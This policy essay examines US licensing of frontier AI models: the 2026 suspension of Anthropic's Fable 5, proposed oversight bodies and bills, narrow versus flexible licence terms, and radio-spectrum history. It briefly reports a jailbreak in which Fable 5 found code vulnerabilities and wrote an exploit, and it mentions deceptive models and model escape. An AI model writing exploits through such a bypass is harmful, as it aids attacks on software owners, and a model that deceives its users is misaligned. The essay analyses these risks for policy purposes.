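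The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched both models off for everyone. The directive restricted people by nationality, and Americans could have kept using the models for any lawful purpose, but in effect it reversed the release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

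Lutnick relied on two legal powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, using that regulation was odd because the regulation deals with a specific group of users. Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

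In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the statute's procedure for interagency review and public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers the controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

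The government relaxed the restriction in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed named organisations to have Mythos 5 without a licence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies them as American cybersecurity firms. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also promised government partners early access to models that advance security-sensitive capabilities, according to The Decoder.

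OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any public order. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release by July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites.

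In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. The framework was to cover early government access and the choice of trusted partners. Outsiders can't tell whether it also limits what those partners may do with a model.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government has taken control of the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but thinks the steps together did. He doubts that OpenAI agreed freely to limit GPT-5.6, because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. He also fears that a president could secretly favour allies when choosing trusted partners.

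Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and co-author of the case for regulating developers as companies, makes a similar argument in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. He expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a standard, but the government cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks. It did not publish a standard explaining why they had passed, so the next developer could learn little from either approval.

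Delay costs developers money even when approval eventually comes. Ball explains that they recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each lost week shortens the period of high earnings. He also argues that developers need large numbers of real users to improve their safeguards. A preview for a hundred companies would reveal far fewer mistaken refusals than a public release, and probably fewer ways around the safeguards.

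Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the Fable 5 decision arbitrary because officials had not agreed on a formal test or threshold and acted after customers had started using the model. It also raises the possibility that hostility to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, motivated the decision.

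Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the government publicly justified the order by saying that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models' abilities. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The same official said that Fable 5 had to stay locked until the national security agencies had strengthened their defences, possibly within a few weeks. CIA director John Ratcliffe later compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

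Officials acted after learning of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. According to TechCentral, researchers at Amazon asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the results as a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argues that the same standard would halt nearly every new release, since no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

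The general concern was well founded. Anthropic itself had held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and both Ball and Conner accept that the government may need to act against dangerous models. The evidence for withdrawing Fable 5 looks weak, although most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the jailbreak. A person close to the company also told Reuters, in a report carried by teiss, that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, which would mean officials reversed their own decision within days.

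The June 12 directive was licensing in the ordinary sense, at least for foreign users, because Anthropic needed permission to serve them. The phrase "de facto" fits GPT-5.6 better, because OpenAI could legally have refused the request but had reason to expect a letter like Anthropic's if it did. The critics can cite Lutnick himself, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

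### Proposals for a permanent system

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, and most of its board members would be technical experts independent of them. The body would test frontier models for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the tests to deploy in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

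This scheme governs the release of models. A developer would know the tests in advance, and TechCentral expects the body to have the developer patch any flaws that emerge later. A developer that failed would need a way to challenge the result, but TechCentral describes none. The government would keep its export powers, so it could still withdraw a model that had passed. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to the voluntary stage because he thinks standards work only when breaking them carries a penalty.

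Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give the decision to a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with a statutory power to block unsafe models. This too is mainly a control on release. In April, Ball had argued against a similar idea, a licensing body like the Food and Drug Administration, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He wrote that general-purpose AI poses too many kinds of risk for one agency to understand, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the agency. He preferred that private organisations inspect developers and verify their safety claims. An agency that covered only a few risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would avoid much of the first problem but would still face political pressure.

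The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, would authorise the government to halt the deployment of dangerous models. How much it improves on the June directive depends on how the law defines danger and whether a developer can contest a finding that its model is dangerous. Conner regards the bill as an early attempt. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

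Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators from a Commerce Department registry would examine developers, who could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who discovered an imminent threat would have 72 hours to notify the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The test is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or of over $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

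The judge could stop the use of a model as well as its release, so the power would cover models already on the market. The developer could presumably contest the evidence in court, and either side could normally appeal the judge's order. On the public evidence, the government would probably have lost the Fable 5 case under this test, because a few minor flaws fall far short of an imminent billion-dollar loss. The bill would also bar every other department, agency and official from suspending a model.

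A company that the law would regulate wrote the draft and set its thresholds high, which is an obvious weakness. A model that made it easy to defraud millions of pensioners would fall outside the judge's power unless the fraud also involved a cyberattack. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, and Democrats have resisted similar provisions before.

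None of these proposals was law by mid-October 2026. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted a separate text on catastrophic AI risks, and Hassabis had hoped to have his standards body running before the end of the year.

In September, the White House and several leading developers made a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promises to maintain strong internal controls, give a team the authority to apply them, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. The company chooses the auditor, who checks whether the controls are in place. The commitment doesn't make a release depend on the audit's result or define permitted uses for customers.

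The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the flexibility of this arrangement and thinks the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke its public promise. But Cato criticises the document for leaving the government's role undefined. A new developer that never signed would have no clear duties, and a company that passed its audit would not know whether officials could still impose export controls on its model.

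## Should a licence name the permitted uses or leave the use open?

Among the licences in force in 2026, the H200 export licence leaves most civilian uses open, while Anthropic's Red Team Access covers only listed kinds of security work. Both are less than a year old, so they provide little evidence about which approach works better. American radio regulators have faced the same choice since the 1920s, and their experience provides much more evidence, although radio differs from AI in important ways.

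### The case for narrow terms

A licensor that starts with narrow terms can widen them later, but it can't always repair the damage from terms that were too wide. If a licensee uses a model to write a new attack tool and posts it online, cancelling the licence does not recall the copies. Starting with narrow terms makes more sense if the licensor expects to understand the risks better in a year. However, waiting can also do irreversible harm, since a patient who dies this year gains nothing if the licensor permits drug research next year. The case for narrow terms is therefore strongest where the harm from the worst outcome would far exceed the benefits lost by waiting.

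A licensor can also test a use that it has named. If a hospital wants a model to spot fractures in X-rays, the licensor can run the model on several thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and refuse the licence if it misses too many fractures. The licensor can't test "any lawful use" this way, because it has no examples of uses that nobody has thought of. It can only test for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks.

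Tests of a named use may still miss dangers that come from the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive would probably develop during training, and that users generally could not detect it. A deceptive model could mislead a radiologist as easily as anyone else. Narrow terms would limit where it could do harm, but would not remove its tendency to deceive.

Narrow terms can make a breach easier to define. The American exemption for recommender systems allows the exempt chips to be used only for recommendation, so officials who find a chatbot running on them do not have to show that it was dangerous. A ban on "malicious" use would require officials to prove what the user intended. Under either rule, they would still have to find out what the chips were running.

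This advantage disappears if the definition is loose. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when they used AI for decisions that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment to post a job advertisement on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the post. HB 1709 did not create a licence, but anyone who writes a list of permitted uses also has to define what each use covers.

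### The case for flexible terms

Many of the most valuable uses of a technology are unknown when the regulator writes the list of permitted uses. In the early 1980s AT&T, whose laboratories had invented cellular telephone equipment, predicted about a million American subscribers in 1999. There were 42 million by the end of 1996, according to Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). A regulator that used AT&T's forecast to rank uses by expected value would have ranked mobile phones far too low.

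Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the same difficulty with frontier AI. It may open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, and many legislators are generalists with little time to study it. A rule about use also reflects its drafters' assumptions about how people work, so it can outlaw a good idea by accident. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology often come from its spread through the economy rather than from its invention. Employees will probably experiment less if every new use needs approval from head office and then from a licensor.

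A licence holder also tends to know more than the regulator about what the resource is worth in each use. The economist Thomas Hazlett, in *Allocating Radio Spectrum for the "Mobile Data Tsunami"*, argues that outside observers, including government experts, cannot usefully work out how much bandwidth mobile companies need. Competing networks find the answer, which keeps changing, by trying things and seeing what pays. Similarly, a shipping company with access to compute might try a model on route planning, customs forms and engine maintenance, then drop two of the three within a month. Under a narrow licence, it would have to justify all three before finding out which one worked.

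The company knows its own costs and profits best. It may know no more than the regulator about harm to outsiders, and it has less reason to look for such harm. The argument therefore supports letting licence holders choose among harmless uses, but not letting them judge which uses are dangerous.

Lists of permitted uses also give established companies a way to keep rivals out. Hausman notes that a company with a new breakfast cereal only has to persuade supermarkets to stock it and shoppers to buy it. By contrast, an American telephone company with a new service typically had to apply to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and to state regulators, and its potential competitors had good reason to use those proceedings to delay it. Each proposed addition to a list of permitted AI uses would create a similar opportunity for delay. Companies can also lobby over a list of barred uses,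 but they then have to argue that a rival's product is harmful, whereas with a permitted list they only have to keep it from being added.

### A break-even example

Suppose, for illustration, that a licensed model has 100 possible uses. The licensor foresees 60 of them and sorts them correctly, so both a narrow licence and a flexible one allow the good ones and bar the bad ones. Nobody has thought of the other 40, so a narrow licence blocks them all and a flexible licence allows them all.

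Of these 40 uses, 36 produce 1 unit of benefit each and 4 do *h* units of harm each. The net benefit of the flexible licence over the narrow one is therefore 36 − 4*h*, so the flexible licence is better when *h* is below 9. For example, it is better by 16 units when *h* is 5 and worse by 12 units when *h* is 12.

The number of harmful uses matters as much as how harmful each one is. If only 1 of the 40 unforeseen uses were harmful, the flexible licence would be better for any *h* below 39. If 10 were harmful, it would be better only for *h* below 3. Two people who agree about everything else can disagree about the licence because one expects 1 harmful use and the other expects 10.

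A small chance of very large harm can reverse the answer. Suppose three of the four harmful uses do harm of only 2 each, well below the break-even figure. The fourth usually does no harm, but it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with a harm of 10,000. Its expected harm is therefore 100, which is more than the 36 good uses are worth together. The flexible licence now comes out 70 behind.

A licensor's own record would be a poor guide here. In 99 cases out of 100 the disaster would not happen and the flexible licence would finish 30 ahead, so the licensor would probably conclude that flexible terms were safe.

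The licensor may know roughly where a disaster would come from, even if it can't describe the exact use. Suppose it bars all work on attacking power grids. This blocks the dangerous use but also 6 good ones, perhaps including some research on protecting grids. The table shows the expected gain or loss from the 40 unforeseen uses under each licence.

| Unforeseen uses | Narrow licence | Flexible licence | Flexible licence with one domain barred |
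|---|---|---|---|
| **36 good uses, worth 1 each** | 0 | +36 | +30 |
| **3 harmful uses, costing 2 each** | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| **1 use with a 1% chance of costing 10,000** | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **−70** | **+24** |

With these numbers, the bar could block up to 29 of the 36 good uses and the flexible licence would still score higher than the narrow one. This result depends on barring the right domain. If the disaster came from biology instead, the licensor would lose the 6 good uses and still face the risk, for a total of −76. Anthropic made this kind of choice about which domain to bar when it blocked dual-use cyber work in Fable 5.

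The example understates the value of the narrow licence because it assumes that the licensor never approves a new use. A licensor that amended its list quickly would recover some of the 36. The example may also overstate the harm under a flexible licence, since fraud and hacking remain crimes whatever the licence allows. But many people would refuse to weigh a disaster only by its expected harm, and a licensor that agreed would bar a dangerous domain even if allowing it had a slightly higher expected value.

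Nobody knows the real value of *h* for AI, or how many of the unforeseen uses will be harmful. But the record of radio licensing gives some idea of how much can be lost when a narrow licence blocks good uses.

### Radio licences and Coase's objection

The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that can carry wireless signals. Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other, so early broadcasters pressed Congress for rules. Congress created a federal radio commission in 1927 and replaced it with the FCC in 1934.

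The FCC reserved each band of frequencies for a particular service, such as AM radio or television. It then usually chose the licence holders at hearings, which critics call "beauty contests", where applicants competed to show how well they would serve the public. The government therefore controlled both who got a frequency and what they did with it. For example, a taxi company that no longer needed its frequency could not start a television station on it.

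Ronald Coase, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, attacked this system in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He asked why a commission rather than prices should decide between such different uses. In a passage quoted in Essential Scholars' *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he lists police forces, taxi services, oil companies exploring for deposits, broadcasters, and film studios that want to keep in touch with their stars. He thought this variety made the case for prices especially strong. An official would have to judge whether a taxi call is worth more than an oil survey, while in a market each user only has to decide what the frequency is worth to them.

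Interference was the usual reason for government control of the radio spectrum. In *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2010) explain Coase's answer that property owners can use prices to prevent the conflicts that the government prevented by restricting uses. If a broadcaster's signal spills into a frequency that a taxi company owns, the broadcaster can pay the company to accept the interference or buy the frequency. If neither is worth the price, it can turn down its power.

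Coase wanted the government to stop dictating uses and stop choosing users. Regulators at the time liked neither reform. When he presented his ideas to the FCC in 1959, the first question was "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

### What the restrictions cost

R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, cites FM radio as an early example of a technology held back by spectrum regulation. FM had clear technical advantages over AM, but in the 1940s the FCC, encouraged by AM broadcasters, moved it to different frequencies. The FM sets that some listeners had already bought became useless, and FM did not become established in the market until the 1960s. A station with a secure and flexible right to its old frequencies could have kept using them, so the AM broadcasters would have had much less to gain from lobbying.

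Cellular telephony also arrived late, but estimates of the delay differ widely. R Street dates the technology to the 1940s and puts the delay at 40 years. Hausman counts from the early 1970s, when he considers the technology was ready, and puts it at seven to ten years. His figure better measures how long regulation held up the service, because nobody could have bought it before the equipment worked. When American service began in Chicago in late 1983, companies in Japan and Scandinavia were already offering it with equipment that AT&T's laboratories had invented.

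Hausman also estimated what the delay cost consumers. He used prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest American metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993 to estimate how demand changed with price, and from this he inferred how much more people would have paid for the service than they did. The gain came to about $50 billion a year. He put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion, with more than $25 billion lost in a single year. The $100 billion is better read as a rough order of magnitude, because such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about demand at prices nobody has ever charged.

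Narrow terms explain only part of this loss. A company that held a frequency for another service could not build a cellular network on it, so everyone had to wait for the FCC. But the FCC spent much of the time deciding who should provide the service. AT&T wanted a single company in each area, and its potential rivals wanted AT&T kept out. The FCC changed its mind and eventually settled on two companies per area, then held more hearings to pick one of them. A regulator can cause this kind of delay even if its licences leave every use open.

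Voicemail is a clearer case, although it involved telephone networks rather than radio. In 1981 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to offer voicemail as part of its ordinary telephone service, and the FCC refused. The court settlement that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from providing "information services", which included voicemail. The technology was ready and these companies had the network and the customers, so they lacked only permission to offer the service.

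The court lifted the ban in 1988 and the companies began selling voicemail in 1990, which Hausman considers five to seven years late. By 1996 more than 16 million customers had it. Hausman's main estimate is that the service was worth $1.27 billion more to consumers in 1994 than they paid for it. Under other assumptions, his estimates ranged from about $480 million to $2.1 billion.

The FCC refused because it feared that AT&T would subsidise voicemail with money from its telephone monopoly and so undercut other providers. Hausman accepts that this concern had some merit, but objects that the regulators never compared the possible harm with what consumers were losing. The FCC expected competitors to sell voicemail to homes and small businesses, but they never did.

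Greg Rosston, a former FCC economist who commented on Hausman's paper, suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission as a "bargaining tool" to make AT&T open its network to competitors. A regulator that must approve each new use can demand something in return, and the usual arguments about narrow terms leave out this leverage. A similar approach worked with an AI company in June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after the company promised to cooperate on security. In the telephone case, according to Hausman, the tactic harmed consumers.

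### The move to flexible use

The United States began to auction radio licences in 1994 and moved towards flexible-use licences over the same period. Murtazashvili, Palida and Weiss explain in *Institutional Diversity in Spectrum Sharing* that the holder of such a licence can keep others off its frequencies and faces few regulatory limits on the services, technologies and business models it uses. Companies now negotiate many of the arrangements that the regulator, the FCC, used to design. The smartphone industry, for example, depends on contracts between mobile carriers, phone makers and software developers.

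Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of Spectrum Allocation* summarises a panel of economists and policy experts, including Rosston, who considered flexible use a more important reform than auctions, although auctions get most of the attention. An auction of a taxi-only licence gives the licence to the taxi company that will pay the most, but the frequency still carries taxi calls even if a mobile network could serve a million people with it. Flexible terms let the frequency move to a new use as technology changes. The panel's ranking is expert opinion rather than a measurement, and the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate because they arrived together.

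Licence prices provide some support for leaving the use open. The Technology Policy Institute (2013) found that flexible-use licences were more valuable than others, especially if they allowed broadband, and that uncertainty about policy lowered values. But a high price shows only that a licence is valuable to its buyer. A monopoly licence would also fetch a high price, and customers would be worse off.

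Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, looked at customers instead, comparing mobile phone markets in 28 countries using 452 quarterly observations from the start of 1999 to the middle of 2003. They used operators' revenue per minute of calls as a proxy for price, and also recorded how many minutes people used. After adjusting for income, population density and other national conditions, they found that prices were lower in countries with more spectrum available to operators and more competition between them.

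Hazlett and Muñoz used the model to simulate policy changes. Adding 60 megahertz of spectrum to the 170 megahertz already used for American mobile phones reduced prices by about 8% and gave consumers about $8.8 billion a year. In a country like Britain in early 2000, an extra 140 megahertz lowered the price per minute from 27 to 23 cents. The total benefit to British consumers, counting future years, was about $39 billion.

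Britain's actual auction of that much spectrum raised about $34 billion. This money mostly moved from companies to the government, so Hazlett and Muñoz count only a third of it, or $11.3 billion, as a gain to society. That is their figure for the economic damage avoided by collecting less in taxes. They estimate that consumers gained more than three times that $11.3 billion from using the spectrum. In an American case, licence holders went bankrupt and 30 megahertz went largely unused for years while they fought over it. Hazlett and Muñoz estimate that consumers lost about $67 billion between 1997 and 2003.

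This research measures what happens when mobile operators get more spectrum, however they get it, and does not compare narrow licences with flexible ones. A regulator could in principle produce the same benefits by moving a little-used service off its band and giving the frequencies to mobile operators. Flexible terms matter because the licence holder can make that change, or sell to someone who will, without waiting for the regulator. The estimates also depend on a simplified model of very different countries, although Hazlett and Muñoz think the figures are probably too low because they leave out new services that the extra spectrum would make possible.

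Open use does not require exclusive ownership. Wi-Fi runs on frequencies that anyone may use with equipment that meets technical rules, and no company can shut out the others. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's reasoning supports unlicensed as well as licensed spectrum. It says that some economists misread him when they cite him against unlicensed use, because he was attacking government command and control. American chip policy has a rough counterpart to unlicensed spectrum in its exceptions for gaming chips.

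### How far the comparison holds

A company with a flexible radio licence may switch from taxi calls to broadband, but it must keep its signal within limits on power and interference. Regulators can leave the purpose open because interference depends on the signal's frequency, strength and location, not on what it carries. With AI, harm often does depend on the purpose. A program's owner and a thief may both ask a model to find flaws in the program, and the model performs the same computation for each.

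Engineers can measure radio interference, and it usually affects a limited area. The FCC can locate an illegal transmitter by driving direction-finding equipment around a city. A cyberattack written with an AI model can hit computers in many countries at once, and the victims may never learn that AI was involved. A regulator that relies on complaints will therefore hear about radio interference much sooner than about many kinds of AI misuse.

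Interference also normally stops when the transmitter does. In the terms of the break-even example, *h* was usually small in radio and disasters were rare, so flexible terms should have worked well, and apparently they did. This does not show that they would be safe for a technology that might help someone make a biological weapon. The Technology Policy Institute panel itself warned that markets may overlook national security and wider social benefits, and it accepted that regulators would always have to make some decisions.

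A company that loses its radio licence has to stop transmitting, but a former licensee with a copy of a model's weights can keep using them. Compute is more like spectrum, because a cloud provider can cut a customer off. A licensor can therefore offer more generous terms for rented compute than for a model's weights. However, cutting off a customer who has already used the rented chips to train a dangerous model and taken away a copy does not stop them from using it.

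Another weakness of the radio evidence is that Hausman counts what consumers lost while they waited for voicemail and mobile phones, but does not subtract any harm that the restrictions prevented. A fair comparison would need an estimate of the interference and unfair competition that narrow terms avoided, which is much harder to measure than the loss from a missing product. Most of the other evidence also comes from people who favour markets.

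Even with these reservations, the radio record contradicts one common argument for narrow terms, that a competent regulator can list the valuable uses and add new ones as they appear. The FCC had decades of experience and access to the best engineers in the industry, yet it delayed two services that tens of millions of people wanted, one of them because of a concern about competition that it never weighed against the benefits. The record is much less useful for estimating how many dangerous uses a regulator would miss if it left the terms open.

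### Wheeler's objection to licensing

Tom Wheeler opposes any licensing of AI because of his experience chairing the FCC from 2013 to 2017, when he oversaw more than three million radio licences. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he argues that radio licences kept out competitors, discouraged innovation and enriched the companies that held them, which then used their political power to weaken the licence conditions. Broadcasters, for example, originally had to serve goals such as fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually persuaded the government to relax or drop these duties.

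The enrichment was especially obvious when the government charged nothing for the licences. Hazlett records that academics, members of Congress, the White House and others repeatedly called for an end to these "giveaways". Flexible terms alone would not have solved this problem and could have made it worse. A licence that allows any service is worth more than one that allows only taxi calls, so a government that loosens the terms for free gives the holder a windfall. It can avoid this by charging for the wider rights, for instance by auctioning them.

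A defender of AI licensing can answer that radio licences were valuable because they were exclusive, since only one station could broadcast on a given frequency in a given city. A state could license every AI developer that met its safety standard, just as it gives a driving licence to everyone who passes the test, so the licence itself would not create a monopoly. The cost of obtaining it might still favour large companies, which have more lawyers to deal with complicated requirements than start-ups do. Thresholds that exempt smaller developers reduce this problem but do not remove it.

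Wheeler also doubts that licences could control AI in practice. Airwaves are scarce, but anyone can download a model whose weights are public. He compares people who would evade a licence to pirate radio operators. The FCC once shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up. He quotes a claim from a leaked Google email that one person could now experiment with AI in an evening on a "beefy laptop".

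This is a serious objection to licensing everyone who uses a model. It is weaker against a licence for frontier training, which requires too many chips to hide in a home. Belfield's proposal depends on this difference. But the licence would lose much of its value once someone published the weights of an equally dangerous model. A defender can reasonably claim that licensing would delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but would have trouble claiming that licensing could prevent it permanently.

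Wheeler proposes instead to set standards for the effects of AI and apply them to everyone. He gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that emitted a weak radio signal. The FCC required only that the signal meet its standards, and left the toy's design to the manufacturer. Wheeler wants a new federal agency to develop and enforce such standards for AI, including both technical and behavioural rules.

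A standard like this works well when the regulator can measure the effect and a mistake does little damage. A manufacturer can recall a toy that interferes with a neighbour's radio. But if a model causes an epidemic, a penalty comes too late, so the regulator needs some way to stop the model before anyone uses it. Wheeler partly agrees, since he would have the most powerful models tested for dangers in advance. He disagrees with Altman over whether a developer should also need the government's permission to operate.

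The two approaches cover different risks, so a government could adopt both. It could require approval for a handful of frontier models and bar uses in a few dangerous domains, while holding every developer and user to general standards on fraud and discrimination. A small open model that helps a scammer write thousands of convincing letters would fall outside almost any frontier licence, but Wheeler's standards would still apply.

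## What happens when a use appears that the licence did not foresee?

The break-even example assumed that a licence does not change after signing. Real licences run for months or years, and licensees keep thinking of uses that nobody mentioned at the start. More careful drafting cannot solve this, because some uses don't exist yet, others come in too many variants to describe, and others are easy to describe but a licensor could never prove them in court.

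### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover every situation that might arise. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart divided the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract assigns, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They defined ownership as holding the residual rights. If a company rents out a machine for weekdays and the contract doesn't mention Saturdays, the company decides what happens on Saturdays because it owns the machine.

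Grossman and Hart assumed that the parties can bargain when something unforeseen comes up, and will normally reach a deal if there is something to gain. The residual right then affects how they divide the gain, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

Suppose a software company could spend 6 units adapting a licensed model to hospital records. This would make possible a new use worth 10 units, which the licence does not mention. If the licensor holds the residual right, the company must ask for permission after it has spent the money. If the two split the 10 evenly, the company gets 5, which is less than it spent. The company expects this, so it never starts, and a surplus of 4 is lost. If the company holds the residual right, it keeps all 10 and goes ahead.

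The same reasoning can favour the licensor. If the new use depended on costly improvements to the model, and the licensee could use them without paying more, the licensor would have little reason to make them. Under the theory, the residual right should therefore go to the party whose investment matters more. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) and found that assets which are useless apart should have a single owner. A model and the only data centre that can run it would be an example. If they had separate owners, a licensee would need permission from both for every new use, and either owner could hold out for a larger share.

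The theory covers only the contracting parties' gains and losses. A developer and its customer might agree on a new use that harms thousands of other people, and the party that profits most from it may be the least suitable to decide. Where outsiders could suffer serious harm, there is a case for giving the residual right to a regulator, even though this discourages some investment. A licence can also divide the right, for instance by letting the licensee decide about everything except cyberattacks and biological weapons.

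### The drafting tools

The simplest rule is a narrow licence, which bars any use it does not mention. The licensor keeps the right to decide on unforeseen uses, but licensees are tempted to describe new uses as permitted ones. A bank licensed for "customer support" may decide that this includes chasing late payments. A more scrupulous bank asks first and waits for an answer, so the rule can penalise the licensees who follow it most carefully.

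A flexible licence has the opposite default and allows a harmful use until the licensor notices it and adds it to the list of prohibited uses. By then, other companies may have built products around that use and will lobby against the change. A cautious drafter may try to avoid this by barring broad categories of use at the outset, but the licence then loses much of its flexibility.

A general clause is meant to cover unforeseen uses without naming them. It might allow any use "for the benefit of patients" or forbid any use that "harms others". Such a clause is hard to apply. An insurer could use a model to detect false claims, which benefits honest patients through lower premiums but harms those whose genuine claims the model rejects, so both sides could cite the clause. Whoever has the final say on its meaning holds the residual right in practice. A drafter who doesn't specify who that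 is only postpones the decision about unforeseen uses.

The licensor may instead reserve the power to change the terms at any time. Anthropic comes close to this by keeping the right to narrow or withdraw cyber access at its sole discretion. The licensor can then respond to a new danger within hours, but the software company in the earlier example is back in its original position, because the licensor can wait until the company has spent the money and then demand a share. The licensor could reduce this problem by promising several months' notice for all but urgent safety changes.

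Scheduled reviews give licensees more certainty, because the terms don't change between reviews. But if a licensor reviews its terms every January, a dangerous use that appears in February may continue for eleven months, and leading developers now release several models in that time. Reviews can also become a formality if nobody has collected evidence since the last one.

If a licence expires on a fixed date, the licensor can end it without proving wrongdoing, and the licensee has to apply again to continue. But expiry discourages long projects, because a company will hesitate to begin a two-year drug study on a licence with eight months left. If the licensor deals with this by renewing almost automatically, it can no longer rely on expiry to end licences.

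A fast route to approval lets the licensee ask about one new use without reopening the whole licence. It is hard to decide what should happen if the licensor misses its deadline, because approval by default will let dangerous uses through when the office is overloaded, while refusal by default makes the deadline of little use to the licensee. Pressure to decide quickly can also weaken the checks, as the reports of rushed H200 approvals suggest. Anthropic sets no deadline for its riskiest tier of cyber access, which seems sensible, although applicants in that tier can't plan around a decision date.

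Revocation works only after the licensor learns of the harm, so it can stop an ongoing fraud but cannot undo a theft of data. It may also be too severe to use. If a hospital relies on a model for its emergency department, the licensor will hesitate to cut it off over one doctor's violation, and the hospital's managers will know this. The licensor can more credibly threaten to suspend one user or one function.

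### The break-even point when licences can change

In the original example, 36 of the 40 unforeseen uses were worth 1 unit each and the other 4 did *h* units of harm each. The flexible licence was better when *h* was below 9. Now suppose the narrow licensor adds good uses to its list as they appear, and so recovers a share *r* of their value. For example, if a use would be valuable for three years and approval takes one year, *r* is two thirds. Suppose also that revocation prevents a share *s* of the harm under the flexible licence.

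The narrow licence now produces 36*r*, and the flexible licence produces 36 − 4*h*(1 − *s*). The flexible licence is therefore better when

*h* < 9(1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*).

If amendment recovers two thirds of the value and revocation prevents none of the harm, the threshold falls from 9 to 3. If revocation instead prevents half of the harm, the threshold rises to 6. The table gives the threshold for several combinations.

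| | Revocation prevents no harm | Revocation prevents half | Revocation prevents three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No amendment** | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| **Amendment recovers two thirds of the value** | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| **Amendment recovers eight ninths of the value** | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A licensor that can approve good uses quickly loses little by starting with narrow terms. But the formula assumes that the licensor approves only good uses. If it speeds up approval by checking less, it will also approve some harmful uses.

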